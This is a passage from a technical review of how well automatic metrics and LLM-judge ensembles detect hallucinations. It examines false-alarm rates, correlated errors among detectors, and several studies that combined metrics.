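RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors arose in ordinary output. But the 87.7% false-alarm rate comes from only 65 faithful texts, and its plausible range is 77% to 94.5%. Random flagging with the same catch rate would produce a false-alarm rate at the top of that range, so the score may carry a little information about these errors or none.

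The WikiBio result is even less certain. About 92% of its 238 biographies contain hallucinations, so only about 19 are faithful. Even if Sinha tested all of them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The detector's 91.6% accuracy is also no better than that of a program that flags every biography.

### Errors in Sinha's interpretation

Sinha reports that the score reverses direction in WikiBio, where hallucinations score higher than faithful texts. But the paper's averages differ in the same direction in both datasets (0.162 against 0.066 in WikiBio, and 0.332 against 0.302 in HaluEval), and only the size of the gap changes.

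Sinha argues from this supposed reversal that detection gets harder as models improve, because older models invent obvious falsehoods while newer ones make plausible errors that embeddings cannot detect. A reading of 30 examples from each dataset gives the argument some support. In WikiBio, 73% of the hallucinations were invented biographical facts, while in HaluEval 87% were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. But HaluEval's errors may be subtle because Li and colleagues asked for plausible ones. In RAGTruth, where the errors were not requested, false-alarm rates were similar for text from OpenAI's models (89%), Llama-2 (86%) and Mistral (88%).

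The paper also concludes that the false-alarm rate on real hallucinations stays "above 90% regardless of operating point". Its own estimate of 78% at the judge's catch rate contradicts this, as do the results for RAGTruth and WikiBio.

### AlignScore and BERTScore

Sinha did not test AlignScore or BERTScore. The word-matching part resembles BERTScore's precision, but it counts the words whose similarity falls below a cutoff instead of averaging the similarities. The entailment part resembles AlignScore, but it uses a general entailment model and keeps the lowest sentence score instead of the average. The result for the two entailment models suggests that a better-trained model could lower false alarms considerably. Chen and colleagues also found that a small entailment model filtered claims in biographies at least as well as the language models they prompted to score claims.

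The closest evidence for BERTScore comes from Janiak and colleagues, who applied a threshold to its scores for short answers, without conformal calibration. BERTScore flagged 93% of Llama's wrong answers and 99% of Mistral's, but only 61% and 59% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A language model judged which answers were wrong.

A developer could calibrate either metric on hallucinations from the system they want to check. They would also need to score a sample of that system's faithful texts, because they can't estimate the false alarm rate from hallucinations alone.

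## Why combining metrics still leaves gaps

A developer who doubts a single metric can combine several into an ensemble. The ensemble catches more errors if its members fail on different claims, but it cannot catch an error that all of them miss. Its value therefore depends on how often the metrics make the same mistakes, which their separate accuracies do not show.

### Rules for combining

There are several common ways to turn a set of scores into one decision:

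- average the scores and apply one threshold
- learn a weight for each metric from labelled claims, then apply a threshold to the weighted result
- flag a claim if any metric flags it
- flag a claim if most metrics flag it
- flag a claim only if all metrics flag it

Averaging works well only if the scores use similar scales. If BERTScore runs from 0.85 to 1 in practice and an entailment score runs from 0 to 1, the entailment score largely determines the average. Averaging can also hide an error that one metric correctly detected. Sinha's equally weighted score failed on HaluEval, as did its three components.

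Learned weights can reduce both problems. Logistic regression, a common method, computes the probability of a hallucination from the scores s₁ to sₙ:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + ... + wₙsₙ

Training picks the weights that best fit the labels, so a useless metric can get a weight near zero.

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same unsupported claim 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Flagging a claim when any detector flags it would then catch 99.2% of unsupported claims. But a supported claim passes only if none of the three flags it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the false-alarm rate rises to 27.1%.

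Now suppose that all three detectors miss the same 15% of errors. Each one still misses 20% of errors overall, so it misses about 5.9% of the other 85%. False alarms are independent, as before.

| Rule | Missed errors, independent | Missed errors, 15% invisible | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Flag if any detector flags | 0.8% | 15.0% | 27.1% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 10.4% | 15.8% | 2.8% |
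| Flag only if all three flag | 48.8% | 29.1% | 0.1% |

Once the invisible errors are included, counting a text as wrong if any detector flags it misses 15% of errors instead of 0.8%. Using ten detectors of the same kind would still miss 15% and would raise the false-alarm rate to 65%. The majority rule looks better here, since it misses only slightly more errors and raises about a tenth as many false alarms.

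Lowering the threshold would catch more errors, but it would also flag many supported claims. If the detectors score the invisible errors just like supported claims, catching 95% of all errors means flagging two thirds of the invisible ones, and therefore about two thirds of the supported claims too. Learned weights have the same limit, because any formula that uses only the scores must treat two claims with identical scores the same way, even if one is false.

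### The limit of averaging

The effect of shared mistakes on an average can be calculated. Suppose each of N metrics returns the correct score plus an error. The errors have the same mean b, called the bias, and the same variance σ², and the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of r. The mean squared error of the average score is then:

b² + σ² (r + (1 − r)/N)

The variance of the sum of the errors is Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ². Dividing it by N² gives the variance of the average, which is the second term. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, so adding metrics reduces the independent noise but leaves the squared bias, b², and the shared part of the noise, rσ².

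The table shows the mean squared error for b = 0.1 and σ = 0.2.

| Number of metrics | r = 0 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0.026 |

Averaging metrics can partly cancel opposite biases, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. For example, if every metric scores copied sentences 0.1 too high, their average is also 0.1 too high.

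The formula also assumes the metrics are equally accurate. Suppose two unbiased metrics have independent errors with variances of 0.01 and 0.09. The variance of their plain average is (0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.025, so the developer would do better to use the first metric alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 lower the variance to 0.009, which is only slightly better than the first metric's 0.01.

### Nine judges and two votes

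Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for language-model judges. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailed, neutral or contradicted, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information as N correlated ones is

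N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

which is 1 divided by the bracket in the formula for averaging. For nine judges it gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also tried methods that give more accurate judges more weight, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

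Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers. A third of the pairs were drawn from those the annotators disagreed on most, and a judge is marked wrong even if it agrees with a large minority of them. In Kohli's simulations, the difficulty of the pairs explains only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset, but the simulations sort the pairs into just three or ten levels of difficulty. The judges are older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the correlation may differ for current models.

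*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports a similar result for hallucination detection. Three ensembles of language models gave more stable results than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure. The paper suggests this is because the models' errors were correlated.

### Why metrics share mistakes

Metrics that check text against the same source will all miss errors in that source. AlignScore, an entailment model and a good judge should all rate the Curie passage's wrong date for the chemistry prize as supported, so no combination of their scores can reveal the mistake.

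Combining metrics also leaves gaps when the metrics were trained similarly. One of the MiniCheck models is AlignScore's model with further training, so the two are far from independent. Many other metrics depend on entailment models trained on the same few collections of sentence pairs. Metrics can also all rely on wording, and then a copied sentence with one wrong date may score highly on all of them.

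Published miss rates sometimes show that a combination of metrics must miss many errors, even without data on which errors the metrics share. On AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries on which every metric did poorly, Godbole and Jia's figures imply that AlignScore caught 6.8% of the unfaithful summaries, GPT-4-turbo 28.8% and Bespoke-7B 30.5%. If no two of them caught the same summary, together they would catch 66.1%. Flagging every summary that at least one of them marks as unfaithful would therefore still miss at least a third of the unfaithful summaries. If Bespoke-7B caught every summary that the other two caught, the combination would miss 69.5%.

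On other texts, two detectors can complement each other well. Liu and colleagues compared the errors of gpt-6-sol, a general model, with those of Perplexity Decider, a decision model. Both were wrong on 4% of the items that tested consistency with a source. Of the items that at least one model got wrong, both got 13% wrong. On items that tested logical consistency, both got 50% of such items wrong.

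These figures imply that the models were wrong on an average of roughly 17% or 18% of the items in each group. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 3% of items. Their errors were close to independent when they checked a text against its source, but coincided about four times as often as chance would predict when they checked its logic. Combining the two models should help much more with checking faithfulness than with catching faulty reasoning.

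### Two tests of mixed ensembles

In *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection*, Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz (2023) tested a plain average of metric scores on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate, and each biography's human rating was the average of these marks. The ensemble gave the same total weight to each of seven families of metrics: word overlap, sentence matching, question answering, entailment, extracted facts, agreement between repeated outputs, and two language-model judges.

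The ensemble's correlation with the human ratings was 0.82. QAGS, which uses question answering, had the highest correlation of the metrics not based on a judge, at 0.75. But GPT-3.5 alone reached 0.85 and GPT-4 alone 0.89, so averaging GPT-4 with weaker metrics lowered the correlation. Without its judges, the ensemble fell behind QAGS.

Forbes and colleagues say that for an ensemble to help, its members should be about equally accurate and their errors should be mostly uncorrelated. They blame the result on unequal accuracy and consider the metrics diverse enough, but their own table casts doubt on that diversity. A sentence-matching metric called SMART-2 and the trained version of SummaC had correlations of only 0.61 and 0.50 with the human ratings, but 0.84 with each other. The correlation between the two is still 0.78 after controlling for the human ratings, so a large part of what they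 add to the average is shared error.

Forbes and colleagues then built an ensemble from GPT-4 alone by running the same prompt at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and averaging the scores. The averaged scores had a correlation of 0.901 with human ratings, compared with 0.895 for the best single run. A small gain was to be expected because every pair of runs had a correlation of at least 0.92. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in a model's scores but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time.

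A larger test, by Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, covered dialogue and question answering. The ensemble had five members:

- the consistency score from UniEval
- a form of BERTScore that compares a response with its source
- a question-answering metric
- Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue
- a judge that the paper calls GPT-4, though an appendix identifies it as the smaller GPT-4o-mini

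A form of factor analysis combined the five metrics into one score. This method uses only how the metrics vary together, without labels, so it cannot identify which metrics are right.

The table shows the ensemble's area under the precision-recall curve and its weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses, weighted by how common each is. Only weighted F1 is available for the judge. CMU, TC and WoW are three sets of dialogue responses in the Begin benchmark.

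| Dataset | Ensemble, area under curve | Ensemble, weighted F1 | Judge, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin CMU | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Begin TC | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Begin WoW | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

In its main comparison, the paper compares the ensemble's average of 0.72 with the judge's 0.74 and calls the ensemble a close second. These averages are based on different measures, so they do not show which method is better. On weighted F1, the two are almost equal, with averages of 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.74 for the judge.

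The averages hide large differences between datasets. The ensemble's area under the curve was 0.96 on Begin WoW but 0.42 on HaluEval dialogue, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Four of its five members, including BERTScore, also had a higher weighted F1 on HaluEval dialogue than the ensemble did. A developer who tested the ensemble only on Begin WoW would not have seen these weaknesses.

Two of the ensemble's higher scores, a weighted F1 of 0.75 on Begin CMU and 0.74 on Begin TC, also don't show that it can tell hallucinated responses from the rest. It flagged every response in those sets except one. More than 80% of the responses there contain hallucinations, so a program that flagged everything would get the same scores.

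Kulkarni and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the metrics and suggest that some of them may capture complementary aspects of hallucination, which would make combining them useful. Weak correlations can also result from noise. A metric that returned random numbers would correlate weakly with every other metric, and several of these metrics performed at or below chance on some datasets.

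### When learned combinations help

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) provides the best evidence for combining metrics. The study tested four models from Google and OpenAI on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers. Its detectors had no source or reference text, so they relied on signs of uncertainty: the probabilities the model gave to its own words, its stated confidence, and how closely ten further answers to the same prompt agreed with the original. For short answers, one measure of agreement was BERTScore, which compared the model's original answer with its other answers.

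Chauhan and colleagues trained several kinds of ensemble on labelled answers, including logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.882 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.845 to 0.863 on short factual questions. Simple ensembles often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers to reach their best results.

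Combining scores helped more when the scores were more varied. Ensembles of scores that compare several answers beat their best member in 19 of 20 cases. Ensembles that used only word probabilities from a single answer did so in 11 of 20, probably because those scores all summarize the same numbers.

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test data, which favours the single score, but they also report the best of four ways of combining scores, which favours the ensemble. The improvement held up fairly well on similar data: ensembles trained on one dataset beat the best single score on a related dataset in 23 of 28 cases. They did not test whether the improvement carries over to a different kind of task, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or to a different model.

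These ensembles can still miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model wrongly answers "1905" every time someone asks when Curie won the physics prize, every measure of agreement between its answers will be high. On reading comprehension questions, the best ensembles reached an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.77, so they ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about 23% to 30% of comparisons. Chauhan and colleagues warn against treating the scores as guarantees of correctness.

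Learned weights can also make detection worse. *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four detectors that use a language model's internal representations. On HaluBench, where single detectors already scored at least 0.91, the ensemble added 0.041. On TruthfulQA and RAGTruth, where they scored about 0.73 and 0.57, it scored 0.031 and 0.062 below its best member. *PARALLAX* attributes these losses to the weights amplifying noise. Weak detectors cannot fully explain the losses, because Chauhan and colleagues improved on scores of around 0.7. The four detectors all started from the same internal representations, which may have left little independent information to combine.

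Some researchers use agreement between metrics to choose training data. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had a model write two similarly worded summaries of each document. They scored both with SummaC and with SBERTScore, which applies BERTScore's idea to whole sentences. They kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, then trained the model to favour that summary. The metrics' different scales don't matter here because each metric is used only to rank the two summaries.

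This filter removes pairs on which one metric is wrong and the other is right, but it keeps pairs on which both are wrong. Using AlignScore to evaluate the trained models adds another problem, because AlignScore measures entailment, as SummaC does, and the two may well be wrong about the same summaries. Ye and colleagues also used FactCC and had ChatGPT compare the summaries, which makes the evaluation less dependent on AlignScore.

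### When metrics disagree

Two good metrics can flag quite different claims. Godbole and Jia compared Bespoke-7B and GPT-4-turbo, which had similar balanced accuracy and were the top two on LLM-AggreFact when the benchmark came out. Of the claims that at least one metric flagged, the share flagged by both was below 50% on five of 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. Overlap was lower on datasets where unsupported claims were rare.

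Low overlap between what two metrics flag as errors is a good reason not to study a system's errors with only one metric, since another would produce a different list. Reviewers can start with the cases where the two metrics disagree, because at least one metric must be wrong about each. But low overlap does not show that the two metrics together catch more errors than either alone.

Suppose two metrics check 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims. Both catch the same 80 errors and miss the same 20, but each also flags 90 supported claims that the other accepts. Together they flag 260 claims, of which only 80 overlap (31%). All the disagreement comes from false alarms, so using both metrics catches no more errors than using one.

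The amount of disagreement is also a poor guide to shared misses in the three-detector example. The table applies that example to 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported.

| | No detector flags | Some flag | All flag | Errors among claims that none flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 693 | 280 | 27 | 0.4 |
| 15% of errors invisible | 700 | 264 | 36 | 7.5 |

Without labels, a developer can see only the first three columns of numbers, which are similar in both rows. Slightly different false-alarm rates could easily explain the small differences between them. Yet almost 19 times as many errors remain in the second case. The ensemble is still useful there, since about 1% of the claims that no detector flags are unsupported, compared with 5% of all claims. But a developer who assumed the detectors were independent would expect one error in about 1,700 unflagged claims, when the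 true figure is one in 93.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives a method for establishing that two models share errors, but the method cannot identify which of the claims they agree on are wrong. The paper therefore also trains detectors to recognise false agreement from the models' internal representations. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.83 on film reviews but only 0.54 to 0.68 on three other datasets, one of which tests entailment. The amount of shared error varied widely between pairs of models, even within one dataset.

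Another approach is to add new evidence rather than more judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of judges that assess factual claims without a reference and can all miss the same altered fact. It estimates when the judges are likely to share a mistake and, in those cases, checks the claims they accept against evidence. This can expose an error that no judge would find from memory, provided the evidence is correct.
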